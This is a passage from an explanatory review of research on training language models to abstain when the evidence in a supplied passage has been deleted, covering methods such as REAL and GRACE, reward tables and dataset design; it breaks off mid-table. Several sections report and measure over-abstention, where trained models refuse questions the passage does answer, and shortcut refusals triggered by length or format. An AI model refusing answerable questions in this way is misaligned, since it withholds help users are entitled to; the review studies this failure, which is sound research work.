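Deng and colleagues applied the paired loss to fact-checking in a method called Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning (REAL). Each training example consists of a claim and a numbered list of sentences. The model has to reply with a verdict (support, refute or not enough information) and the numbers of the sentences that justify it. For the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, the first sentence of the document is enough evidence, so the target is "support" with sentence 1 as evidence. In the deleted version, only that sentence is removed, and the target becomes "not enough information" with an empty list.

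FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to justify each verdict, but they may not have marked every sentence that would justify it. To find the missing evidence, Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-32B search each document independently, then added the sentences that at least two of the models picked. REAL thus uses models to decide what to delete, whereas Atanasova and colleagues used them after deletion to check the result. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may still miss some evidence.

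They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the result, then tested it by repeatedly removing whatever evidence it cited:

1. The model gives a verdict on the full document and cites its evidence.
2. The test deletes the cited sentences and asks for a new verdict.
3. This repeats until the model has been through four rounds of deletion.

If *a*₀ is the accuracy on the full documents and *a*₁ to *a*₄ are the accuracies after each round, always measured against the original verdict, the scores are:

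- **Immediate sensitivity** = 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀, the share of the original accuracy lost after one deletion.
- **End-state retention** = 1 − *a*₄/*a*₀, the share lost after four. Despite the name, a high value means that the model retained little.
- **Ideal offset** = 1 − the average of *a*₁ to *a*₄.

Deng and colleagues report all three as percentages. On FEVER, immediate sensitivity was 43.8% for the untrained Llama model, 10.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 99.1% with REAL. The ordinarily fine-tuned model still gave its original verdict on about 86% of the claims after losing the sentences it had cited, while the REAL model did so on fewer than 1%.

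Ordinary fine-tuning therefore made the model much less responsive to missing evidence than it had been before. This is partly because Deng and colleagues left out FEVER's own "not enough information" claims, since finding documents for them would have required a separate search system. The model learned to choose between "support" and "refute" but never saw an example where it should abstain. The comparison is strong evidence that a model needs such examples, but little evidence about whether deletion supplies better ones than the omitted claims.

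### Transfer and the two components

Deng and colleagues trained only on FEVER but tested on FEVER, SciFact (scientific claims checked against research abstracts), Climate-FEVER (climate claims checked against Wikipedia) and Check-COVID. They also trained versions with only one of REAL's two components, either the deleted contexts or the repaired annotations. The table gives the accuracy of the verdicts before any deletion, and the range of immediate sensitivity across the four datasets.

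| Training | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID | Immediate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 82.7% | 69.4% | 83.1% | 37.1–47.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 90.0% | 84.5% | 87.9% | 3.9–10.8 |
| Repaired annotations only | 96.1% | 91.1% | 84.8% | 91.1% | 7.7–14.4 |
| Deleted contexts only | 94.3% | 88.0% | 77.4% | 83.5% | 92.8–98.8 |
| Both (REAL) | 95.7% | 89.4% | 74.9% | 88.9% | 92.2–99.1 |

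Deletion accounts for nearly all of the change in sensitivity, and the change carries over to new subjects. After four rounds, REAL's end-state retention was 100 on each of the three datasets it had not trained on. Results were similar for a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, whose immediate sensitivity rose from 60.0 to 99.0 on FEVER and reached between 86.7 and 95.0 on the other datasets.

The repair mainly improves the model's choice of evidence. When Deng and colleagues added it to the deleted contexts, the share of the marked evidence that the model cited on SciFact rose from 42% to 73%. The repair also raised that share from 43% to 75% in models that never saw a deleted context, so most of the gain must come from more complete targets for the full documents. Deng and colleagues instead attribute the poor result without the repair to evidence left in the deleted contexts.

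Verdict accuracy better supports their explanation. On FEVER, the repair made no real difference to ordinary fine-tuning but added 1.4 points when the training included deletions. On Check-COVID, it added 3.2 points without deletions and 5.5 with them. Leftover evidence would produce this pattern. The exception is Climate-FEVER, where the repair lowered REAL's accuracy by 2.5 points.

### The cost in accuracy

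REAL beats the untrained Llama model on all four datasets, which supports Deng and colleagues' statement that the gain in evidence dependence does not reduce fact-checking performance. Ordinary fine-tuning is the fairer comparison, since it uses the same claims, and the statement does not fully hold there. REAL's accuracy on Climate-FEVER was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. It was also about half a point lower on FEVER and SciFact, and one point higher on Check-COVID.

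Even this understates how much deletion lowers accuracy, because REAL also benefits from the repaired annotations. When both versions had the repaired annotations, adding deleted contexts lowered accuracy on every dataset, by 0.4 points on FEVER, 1.7 on SciFact, 9.9 on Climate-FEVER and 2.2 on Check-COVID. Each version was trained only once, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the drop on Climate-FEVER is too large to dismiss as noise.

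Climate-FEVER supplies isolated sentences from several articles instead of a coherent document. A model that has learned to abstain when evidence is missing may abstain too readily when the evidence comes in pieces. Every test claim has a verdict of "support" or "refute", so any abstention on the full text counts as an error, and nothing leads the ordinarily fine-tuned model to abstain. Some of that model's extra accuracy may come from memory, which a checker restricted to the supplied text should not use. Accuracy alone does not show how much of the ten-point loss came from refusing needlessly and how much came from no longer giving verdicts that the evidence never supported.

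Combining the two conditions, as pairwise accuracy does, gets closer to an answer. On Climate-FEVER, REAL gave the correct verdict for 74.9% of claims before any deletion and for 3.3% after one deletion. So it must have been right with the evidence and dropped the verdict without it on at least 71% of claims. For the ordinarily fine-tuned model, that share is at most 19%. REAL is therefore about ten points less accurate here than the ordinarily fine-tuned model, but at least 50 points better at handling both conditions.

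That comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary fine-tuning. The test removes the evidence a model cites, and on Climate-FEVER the ordinarily fine-tuned model cited only about a third of the marked evidence, compared with nearly two thirds for REAL. The evidence left after the deletion may have been enough to justify keeping its verdict.

### Abstention or error?

All three scores measure lost accuracy, so a model can score well by giving wrong answers after the deletion. If two models classify 100 claims correctly, and after the deletion one always answers "not enough information" while the other swaps "support" and "refute", both score 100 on immediate sensitivity. The ideal offset also doesn't account for starting accuracy, so a model that abstained on every claim, even before the deletion, would get a perfect score.

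Deng and colleagues counted direct switches between "support" and "refute". REAL made them in 0.05% of cases on FEVER and at most 0.57% on the other datasets, compared with 1.0% to 3.0% for the untrained Llama model, so almost all of REAL's lost accuracy comes from abstaining. They don't report this count for ordinary fine-tuning, but that model lost too little accuracy for the count to matter much.

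A larger doubt is that training and testing both remove the relevant sentences from a numbered list and treat "not enough information" as the right response. If the remaining sentences keep their original numbers, for instance, a gap in the numbering would reveal the deletion. The transfer to other datasets shows that REAL did not merely memorise facts about FEVER, but it cannot rule out such a cue, because the sentences are deleted in the same way in every dataset. A stronger test would use documents that never contained the evidence.

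### What Deng and colleagues found inside the model

Deng and colleagues also examined the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. They took the activations from the last layer just before the reply, which form a long list of numbers, or vector. For each claim they recorded h₀ with the full document, hᵣ after *r* rounds of deletion, and h_K with no document and an instruction to use general knowledge. They then calculated

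Dᵣ = cos(hᵣ − h₀, h_K − h₀)

The cosine is 1 if deleting the evidence moves the activations in the same direction as removing the document and asking for an answer from memory, and 0 if the two directions are unrelated.

In the untrained model, the value rose over the rounds on FEVER, SciFact and Check-COVID, going from 0.427 to 0.456 on SciFact. In the REAL model it stayed roughly level, at about 0.43 on SciFact. On Climate-FEVER the two models' confidence intervals overlapped. Deng and colleagues conclude that REAL stops the model from relying on memory when the evidence has been deleted.

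The measurements fit that conclusion but support it only weakly. Deng and colleagues compared REAL only with the untrained model, so the level line could be an effect of fine-tuning in general. It could also be level because REAL changes nearly all of its verdicts after the first deletion and has few left to change, while the untrained model keeps changing its verdicts through all four rounds.

### Do models already detect missing evidence?

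Training could teach a model to detect that evidence is missing, or to act on something it already detects. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) provide evidence for the second possibility in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. They used questions about passages and two models they did not fine-tune, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. For each model, they averaged the activations over answerable questions and over unanswerable ones, then subtracted the first average from the second to get a direction in activation space. They scored each new question by how far its activations point along this direction, and used a threshold on the score to predict whether the question was answerable.

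The direction outperformed the models' replies by the widest margin on RepLiQA, whose documents people wrote specially so that no model could know their contents. The direction identified 96.1% of the unanswerable questions there, while Llama abstained on only 41.9%, even with an instruction that allowed it to. On SQuAD 2.0, the direction identified 80.3% and Llama abstained on 57.3%. On MuSiQue, Llama with the instruction abstained on 89.1%, against 77.8% for the direction, but it also refused so many answerable questions that its overall score was lower.

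Adding the direction to the model's activations raised abstention to 96.8% on unanswerable questions, but also to 95.2% on answerable ones. The intervention therefore made the model refuse more often without making it better at choosing which questions to refuse.

Lavi and colleagues inspected 100 apparent errors by the direction in the model's activations and found that in 26 of them the direction was right and the dataset label was wrong. Wrong labels were most common among "unanswerable" questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where they accounted for 11 of the 25 apparent errors. Earlier researchers had made those contexts by replacing the paragraph that held the answer with a similar one, but the resulting passage sometimes still contained the answer.

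Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for where this information goes unused. They tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets, including MuSiQue questions with a supporting document removed. Just before each reply, they compared the model's scores for the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of a refusal. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, but still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

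They traced the difference to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the model. Those that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the outcome. A small classifier that used these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more often than the models alone. It also cut needless refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%, so the components held information about answerability that the models did not use when choosing.

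### What abstention training leaves alone

Neither study trained the models, so neither shows what training does to the signal. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) examined this, though with missing premises in short problems rather than deleted passages. Li and Gu trained Qwen3-4B on a single question about the cost of a payphone call, with the initial rate omitted. The training target came from a copy of the same model that was instructed to abstain on unanswerable questions, and the trained model learned to behave like that copy without the instruction.

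After ten updates, correct abstention on a varied test set rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. When Li and Gu restored the one missing sentence and repeated the training, abstention was 45.8%. The training problems were otherwise identical, so the gain depended on the missing information.

To test whether the model had become better at detecting unanswerable problems, the researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise these problems from the original model's activations, then applied the classifiers unchanged to the trained model. Their average score was 0.957 on the original model and 0.955 on the trained one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the model became less likely to answer after its own written reasoning had noted that information was missing, with the rate falling from 42.7% to 4.5%.

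*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) draws a similar distinction for impossible mathematics and code questions. Models of up to 70 billion parameters represented the impossibility before replying, but in a direction almost unrelated to the one that governs refusals of harmful requests. The connection may depend on the type of refusal, because *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) found a shared component in the directions for ambiguous, unknown and harmful queries. That paper did not test missing context, but it did find that directions calculated from matched pairs, which differed only in the phrase that made a query unsuitable to answer, changed behaviour more than directions from unrelated sets of queries. Paired examples have the same advantage in training, since the two versions have fewer incidental differences.

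If abstention training mostly changes how a model uses a signal it already has, it can easily make the model refuse too much. Thakur and colleagues tested two models trained with Trust-Align, a method that teaches abstention whenever the retrieved documents don't state the answer. The training raised the smaller model's correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the two models attempted only about 43% of answerable questions, and their accuracy on those they attempted hardly changed. The test partly explains these results, because it also accepts answers from memory. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the training made the models abstain more without improving the trade-off between answering and abstaining.

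But training may do more than shift the threshold. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained models on simple copying tasks and then taught them to refuse one of the tasks. The refusal relied on the components that had been most important for the original tasks, not on a separate change at the output. When the tasks shared components, this seemed to cause refusals of the task the models should still have performed.

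How much a model must learn from deletion training probably depends on what is deleted. A model that already detects a missing paragraph may only need to learn to decline to answer. But the models that Atanasova and colleagues tested overlooked most missing adverbs, so detection would have to improve for gaps that small. Deng and colleagues' hidden-state analysis does not test whether detection improves. Researchers could test this by applying Li and Gu's classifiers before and after training on passages with deletions of different sizes.

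## Which answerable examples must accompany the deletions?

A model can learn to refuse passages with deleted evidence without judging the evidence if another feature distinguishes them from answerable passages. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. Suppose a training set contains the full Harrow Bridge passage, with "1936" as the target, and the version without either date, with a refusal as the target. The second version is shorter, and the deletion may have left an awkward join. A model could get both examples right by refusing short or awkward passages.

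The remedy is to add answerable examples that share the suspicious feature. For example, deleting "and replaced a ferry" also shortens the bridge passage, but the passage still gives the year, so the target answer remains "1936".

### Refusing whenever something is missing

The clearest test of this remedy used optical spectra rather than text. In *Do Multimodal Models Decide Consistently on Equivalent Optical Spectra?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) trained d3-nano, a 2.2-billion-parameter model that picks one option from a list. Its input was a measured spectrum, which records how much light passes through a material at each wavelength. A typical question asks which part of a range contains the lowest point. In the original training data, every spectrum with missing values lacked the point the question asked about, so "cannot be determined" was always the right choice for an incomplete spectrum.

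To find out what the model had learned, Wang and colleagues made two versions of each test spectrum. One was missing the lowest point within the range the question asked about. The other was missing values outside that range, so the question could still be answered. They subtracted the abstention rate on the second version from the rate on the first, so a model that always or never abstains scores 0. The trained model abstained whenever values were missing, even if the question was answerable. When the researchers added incomplete but answerable spectra to the training data, the score on new structures reached 90 to 100 points in all six training runs. Adding the same amount of the original kind of data left the shortcut in place in five of six runs. On spectra of gold nanoparticles, however, models trained on the two datasets performed about equally well, so the benefit may not carry over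 to other data.

Length is a similar cue in text. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compression-Aware Abstention*, studied a memory-saving technique that discards part of what a model has stored about its context. For training data, they kept between 5% and 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in two-hop MuSiQue questions. The target was the answer if at least 80% of every answer-bearing phrase survived, and a refusal if less than 30% of any such phrase survived. They dropped the cases in between. They trained a small add-on to Qwen2.5-7B on about 2,600 of these examples.

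The amount of text left in a passage nearly determines whether the question is answerable. In the test data, none of the 100 contexts cut to 5% still had the evidence, while 69 of the 73 cut to 80% did. A rule that answers only when 80% of the text remains, without reading any of it, scores 0.93. The two main trained versions score 0.84 and 0.86. The comparison favors the rule, because it gets credit for deciding to answer, whereas the models must also answer correctly. Still, a high overall score on such data is not evidence that a model judges whether the passage contains enough information to answer.

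The contexts cut to half their length are more informative, because 22 of those 48 still had the evidence and 26 did not. On these, the rule scores 0.54 and the trained models score 0.65 and 0.69. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari also made two equally long versions of each of the 22 answerable contexts, using the tokens the compression method ranked highest for one and lowest for the other. The better model abstained on all 22 low-ranked versions. It could have done so just by recognising that the words were unimportant, but abstention rose just as sharply when the researchers replaced only the answer-bearing tokens. The model therefore does use the evidence, though probably not exclusively, since it kept answering the same few contexts that had lost the crucial phrase but kept most of their text.

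Which tokens were deleted also mattered. A model trained on the output of one compression method improved by 0.53 on that method, but by only 0.21 on another that discards different tokens. Training on three methods together raised the improvement on the second method to 0.53. Training on random deletions also transferred better than training on the single method, which suggests that variety in the deletions matters more than realism.

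### When the dataset gives the answer away

A developer might take answerable questions from one dataset and unanswerable ones from another, since that is less work than editing passages. Zhang and colleagues tested the consequences with reinforcement learning, using this reward table:

| Reply | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
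| Abstention | −1 | +1 |

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several replies to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. When the context is sufficient to answer the question, even a wrong answer scores higher than a refusal, which is meant to discourage needless refusals.

Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B were trained on three datasets. In the first, the answerable examples were multi-hop questions and the unanswerable ones were single-passage questions. The second reversed this. The third contained paired examples of both types, so each question appeared with a full and a deleted context. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. "Both right" is the looser pairwise score, which also accepts wrong answers to the full context.

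| Training data | Multi-hop: both right | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Single-passage: both right | Over-answering | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 56.6% | 6.5% | 49.9% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| Answerable multi-hop, unanswerable single-passage | 34.2% | 63.4% | 2.6% | 37.1% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| Answerable single-passage, unanswerable multi-hop | 2.7% | 3.3% | 95.6% | 16.0% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
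| Pairs of both types | 71.5% | 18.1% | 10.6% | 79.1% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

With mismatched data, Llama-3.1-8B largely learned to answer one type of question and refuse the other. When the multi-hop training examples were all unanswerable, it refused 95.6% of the answerable multi-hop questions. Llama-3.1-8B is an extreme case. Qwen3-4B's score on multi-hop questions improved even with mismatched data, from 44.1% to 56.1% with one dataset and 58.4% with the other, and reached 68.8% with paired data. Paired data gave all four models their best scores on both types of question.

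Results on ConFiQA, a dataset not used in any of the training, hint at what the cue was. Each ConFiQA question comes with a single short passage. The Llama model that had learned to answer single-passage questions over-answered 83.2% of the unaltered ConFiQA questions, the same rate as on single-passage questions from its own training source. It was therefore probably reacting to the single-passage format rather than to the subject or wording of a particular dataset. The reverse mixture fits this explanation less well, because its over-abstention rate was 27.7% on ConFiQA and 61.7% on the familiar source.

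Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence for keeping pairs together. But the paired set differs from the mismatched sets in two ways. Each question appears both with its full context and with the evidence deleted, and each type of question is answerable half the time. The second difference would be enough to remove the shortcut. Isolating the effect of pairing would require a set with the same balance but no shared questions: half of the multi-hop questions would have full contexts and the other half would have the evidence deleted, with the same split for single-passage questions. Neither the paper nor its appendix includes that comparison.

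The closest substitute is a separate experiment on proportions, in which one mixture is half answerable and half unanswerable. On multi-hop questions, that mixture gave looser scores of 69.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, 59.6% for Llama-3.2-3B and 57.2% for Qwen3-4B, compared with 71.5%, 68.2% and 68.8% for the paired set. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the mixture broke up the pairs. If it did, pairing might be worth between 2 and 12 points, far less than the damage from mismatched sources in the Llama models, but a difference in the number of examples could also explain the gap.

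Training on pairs had little overall effect on scores for mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. The largest drop for Qwen3-4B was about 4 points, on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

### How many of the examples should be answerable?

For the experiment on proportions, Zhang and colleagues varied the answerable share in steps of 25 points and trained three of the four models on each mixture. Averaging the four parts of PFaithBench gives these results for Llama-3.1-8B:

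| Answerable share | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1% | 74.4% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 52.8% |
| 50% | 13.1% | 14.5% | 62.2% |
| 75% | 37.4% | 5.8% | 48.8% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Performance peaks at an even split, which is also where reading the passage has the greatest advantage according to the earlier entropy calculation. The tested proportions are widely spaced, so the true optimum could be well to either side. The Llama models do very badly at both extremes. Qwen3-4B does better after answerable-only training, still declining to answer for about a quarter of the contexts with deleted evidence, but it declined for at least two thirds of them before any training.

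The best share also depends on the reward. In a second version, Zhang and colleagues gave a wrong answer to a full context −1 instead of 0, the same as a refusal. Suppose a model puts the probability that its context is sufficient at *q*, and would answer correctly with probability *p* if it is. Under the first reward table, answering earns *qp* − (1 − *q*) on average and refusing earns (1 − *q*) − *q*. Answering is therefore the better choice when

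*q* > 2 / (3 + *p*)

Under the second version, the condition becomes

*q* > 1 / (1 + *p*)

For a perfect reader (*p* = 1), both thresholds are 0.5. For one that gets only half its answers right, they are 0.57 and 0.67. Punishing wrong answers thus makes a weak reader more likely to decline, even when the passage probably contains the evidence.

The results agree with this. When only a quarter of the examples were answerable, Llama-3.1-8B had a pairwise accuracy of 67.0% on the unaltered ConFiQA questions under the first reward and 1.4% under the second. When three quarters were answerable, it had 55.4% under the first and 65.0% under the second. When half were answerable, the two rewards worked about equally well. A developer who punishes wrong answers more heavily should probably err towards too many answerable examples.

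Training without any answerable examples doesn't always do a model serious harm. Li and Gu's single-problem training reduced accuracy on answerable questions only slightly, probably because ten updates towards an instructed copy of the model are a much weaker training signal than a reward for every refusal. The subject of the training problem hardly seemed to matter, since five short templates about choices and diagnoses, with no numbers or mathematical terms, also increased abstention on mathematics and science questions.

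### Changing a fifth of the answers to "I don't know"

Ordinary retrieval already produces plenty of insufficient contexts, so training examples can also be made without editing any. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) left the contexts alone and changed only the target answers. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 2,000 examples from either MuSiQue or HotpotQA. One version of the training data kept all the original answers. Another replaced 400 of them, chosen at random, with "I don't know". A third replaced the same number, but only where a language model had judged the context insufficient.

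| Training | MuSiQue: correct | Abstained | Wrong | HotpotQA: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Original answers | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| 20% "I don't know", at random | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| 20% "I don't know", insufficient contexts | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

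Models trained on either set with refusals abstained less and were wrong more often than the model without this training. Assigning the refusals to examples with insufficient context, instead of to random examples, raised abstention by about one percentage point. Joren and colleagues had expected the refusals to reduce wrong answers, and they conclude that developing a reliable training strategy needs more work.

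The examples they left unchanged may be part of the reason. The language model judged only 44% of the HotpotQA contexts they drew from to be sufficient, so about 1,120 of the 2,000 training examples were probably insufficient. They relabelled 400, so some 720 would still have trained the model to answer without the evidence. A model that reproduced these targets exactly would refuse just over a third of insufficient contexts. The training examples labelled answerable therefore need checking too.

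Contradictory targets can't be the whole explanation, because the trained model refused far less than a third of the time. The training was light, with at most two passes through the data and a very small add-on to the model. It was also unstable, and the researchers kept the one of two saved versions that gave more correct answers, which tends to favour a model that guesses. The two experiments don't show that deletion itself made the difference, because this one used supervised fine-tuning on retrieved passages, while Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on edited ones.

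### Answerable examples that look unanswerable

A model trained on a balanced set of pairs can still decline too often if all the answerable examples are easy. Real search results mix the right passage with unhelpful ones, and a model that has only seen clean evidence may treat the unhelpful passages as a sign that something is missing. *Hard positives* are examples that include such passages alongside sufficient evidence, so the right target is still the answer.

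Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, used hard positives in a system with two roles. A searcher collects passages, and a generator either answers from them or abstains. The generator earns a point for a correct answer when the passages are sufficient and for abstaining when they are not. The searcher earns a point only if the passages are sufficient and the generator answers, so if the generator abstains despite sufficient passages, the searcher earns nothing either.

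To make each hard positive, the researchers took a sufficient set of passages and ran a new search with the original question. From the top 15 results, they removed any passages already in the set, then added the three lowest-ranked of the rest to the set. These distractors are usually only loosely related to the question.

Without the hard positives, the generator answered less often during training when it had sufficient evidence. Qwen3-8B's average exact-match score on seven question-answering tests fell by 2.6 points from 47.2%. The largest drop was 5.3 points, on the multi-hop test 2WikiMultihopQA. These tests did not allow the generator to abstain, so the drop was not simply due to more refusals. A model that abstains on difficult evidence throughout training probably gets too little practice in answering from it.

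Park and colleagues explain the overcaution with a simple model. Each context has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and the generator answers whenever the difficulty is below a threshold. If the insufficient contexts are spread evenly over the whole range but the ordinary sufficient ones all lie below 0.4, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 adds no correct answers and makes the generator answer another 20% of the insufficient contexts. The best threshold is therefore 0.4 or lower.

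If we now add hard positives with difficulties between 0.4 and 0.6, and the generator can answer half of them correctly, raising the threshold gains half a point for each hard positive and loses a fifth of a point for each insufficient context. Raising it therefore increases the total score when there are more than 0.4 times as many hard positives as insufficient contexts. The researchers prove a general version of this result, but their proof assumes that the generator's answering ability stays fixed and that the labels are accurate. In their experiments, they labeled evidence as sufficient or insufficient by searching for the answer string, a method with the weaknesses described earlier.

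Their reward may itself have encouraged overcaution. It gives a wrong answer and a needless refusal the same score, which makes it a rescaled version of Zhang and colleagues' second reward, with the same threshold of 1 / (1 + *p*). That second reward made the Llama models refuse heavily when answerable examples were scarce. Hard positives might matter less with a reward that scores a wrong answer higher than a needless refusal.

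The noise may not fully explain the result, either. The hard positives were additional examples, so removing them also lowered the answerable share of the generator's training data. A fairer test would replace them with an equal number of clean answerable examples.

Distractors are only one way to make sufficient evidence hard to recognise. Park and colleagues note that real evidence can also be conflicting, misleading or sufficient only in combination. Deleting "opened in 1936" from the bridge passage but leaving the anniversary would create a hard positive of that last kind, provided the target answer is "1936".

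## How often do trained models refuse answerable questions?

The main drawback of training on passages with the evidence deleted is over-abstention, or refusing questions that the passage does answer. In published tests, the share of answerable questions that trained models refuse ranges from almost none to more than half. The training method (supervised fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning) explains only part of that range.

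A rise in correct abstention doesn't prove better judgement, because refusing at random also produces one. Suppose a model abstains on a share *C* of unanswerable questions and attempts a share *T* of answerable ones. If it now withholds a random share *s* of the answers it would have given, the two rates become

*C*′ = *C* + *s*(1 − *C*) and *T*′ = *T*(1 − *s*)

Suppose a model refuses 40% of unanswerable questions and answers 95% of answerable ones. If it withheld half its answers at random, it would refuse 70% of the unanswerable questions and answer 47.5% of the answerable ones. Training has taught the model something about evidence only if the trained model answers more of the answerable questions than this random baseline at the same refusal rate on unanswerable ones. Researchers rarely report this comparison, but readers can usually calculate it from the published figures.

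### GRACE: withheld passages and a staged reward

In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to contexts with the supporting passages removed. Their questions came from HotpotQA and from QASPER, a dataset of questions about research papers. Five search methods, ranging from one that always finds the evidence to one that picks passages at random, each supplied five passages per question. For each method, they randomly split the questions evenly into a sufficient set and an insufficient set. If a search had missed the evidence for a question in the sufficient set, they replaced the lowest-ranked passages with it. In the insufficient set, they replaced each passage marked as evidence with a distractor.

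Each search method had its own random split. If the splits were independent, about 15 of every 16 questions appeared both with and without the evidence, which is close to having paired examples. Only passages that the dataset marks as evidence were removed, so an unmarked passage that repeats the fact would stay in.

The model has to begin its reply either by quoting the evidence or by declaring that the evidence is insufficient. After such a declaration it may still offer an answer from memory, which earns nothing. The reward builds up in stages:

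| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 |
| Right format, wrong judgement of whether the evidence suffices | 0.5 |
| Correctly declares the evidence insufficient | 1.5 |
| Correctly treats the evidence as sufficient | 1.5 plus a content score |

The content score is a weighted sum of two word overlaps, one between the quotation and the marked evidence and one between the model's answer and the known answer.

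This reward favours answering. If the model puts the probability of sufficient evidence at *q* and expects a content score of *c*, answering earns 0.5 + *q*(1 + *c*) on average and declining earns 0.5 + (1 − *q*). Answering is the better choice when

*q* > 1 / (2 + *c*)

The threshold is at most one half, and it falls to one third when *c* is 1. But under the harsher of the two PFaithBench rewards, a reader that gets half its answers right should decline unless *q* exceeds two thirds.

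Zhao and colleagues tested the models on ordinary search results and sorted the questions by whether the search had found the evidence, so the unanswerable test cases are real search failures. In the table, "answerable" is the share of answerable questions that the model answered correctly, so wrong answers lower it as much as needless refusals do. "Unanswerable" is the share of unanswerable questions for which the model signalled that the evidence was missing.

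| Model and training | QASPER: answerable | Unanswerable | HotpotQA: answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 62.3% | 67.3% | 84.1% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 70.6% | 30.7% | 27.4% | 89.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 63.0% | 87.5% | 50.5% |
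| Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE | 70.1% | 74.5% | 88.9% | 44.6% |

On QASPER, GRACE lowered Qwen3-4B's score on answerable questions by 4.6 points and raised its score on unanswerable ones by 32.7. Refusing at random, with the same loss on answerable questions, would have raised the unanswerable score only to about 46%. Llama gained 44 points on unanswerable questions and lost only half a point on answerable ones. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B improved on both scores, although its 5-point gain on the 204 unanswerable questions could be chance. It answered 91.6% of the answerable questions correctly, so it can't have refused more than 8.5% of them.

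Llama's result on HotpotQA is weaker. Before training, the model seems to have refused most questions, whether or not they were answerable. GRACE raised its score on answerable questions from 27.4% to 88.9% but lowered its score on unanswerable ones from 89.2% to 44.6%, so training with refusals can also make an overcautious model answer too readily. The average of the two scores still rose from 58.3% to 66.7%, but supervised fine-tuning on the same data reached 69.0%.

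When Zhao and colleagues supplied only the evidence passages from QASPER, Qwen3-4B answered 83.6% of the questions correctly before training and 76.4% after GRACE, so distractors don't explain the loss.

They also tried simpler HotpotQA training data, in which sufficient contexts contained only evidence and insufficient ones only random distractors. Qwen3-4B still answered 91.2% of answerable questions correctly, but it recognised only 59.8% of unanswerable ones. Park and colleagues' work on hard positives suggests that such clean examples might make a model overcautious. The model didn't become more cautious here, probably because the insufficient contexts were easy too.

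### Is reinforcement learning less prone to over-abstention?

On QASPER, supervised fine-tuning did worse than GRACE on both kinds of question, for both models. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the supervised targets were fixed templates without reasoning, while reinforcement learning let the models reason before replying. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the missing reasoning worsened the results of supervised fine-tuning. They also ran each experiment only once.

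Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, found that one form of supervised fine-tuning, R-tuning, made needless refusals more common, while another, in-context fine-tuning, reduced them. R-tuning sets a refusal as the target for questions the model gets wrong. In-context fine-tuning adds helpful and unhelpful passages to the training prompts, and in the paper's version the target is a refusal only if neither the passages nor the model's memory supplies the answer. The paper uses a broader definition of a needless refusal, which includes declining a question that the model could have answered from memory.

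The proportion of refusals in the training data also matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* reports that accuracy on medical and mathematical questions without passages fell significantly after supervised fine-tuning in which a randomly chosen 30% of the targets were refusals.

Reinforcement learning can produce far more refusals than this. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B as a *search agent*, a model that issues its own searches before it answers. They mixed 10% to 30% refusals into the supervised data, or the same shares of unanswerable questions into the reinforcement learning data. They ran reinforcement learning both from scratch and after supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 worked searches.

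| Share added | Supervised: refused | Correct | RL from scratch: refused | Correct | RL after supervised: refused | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 53.0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
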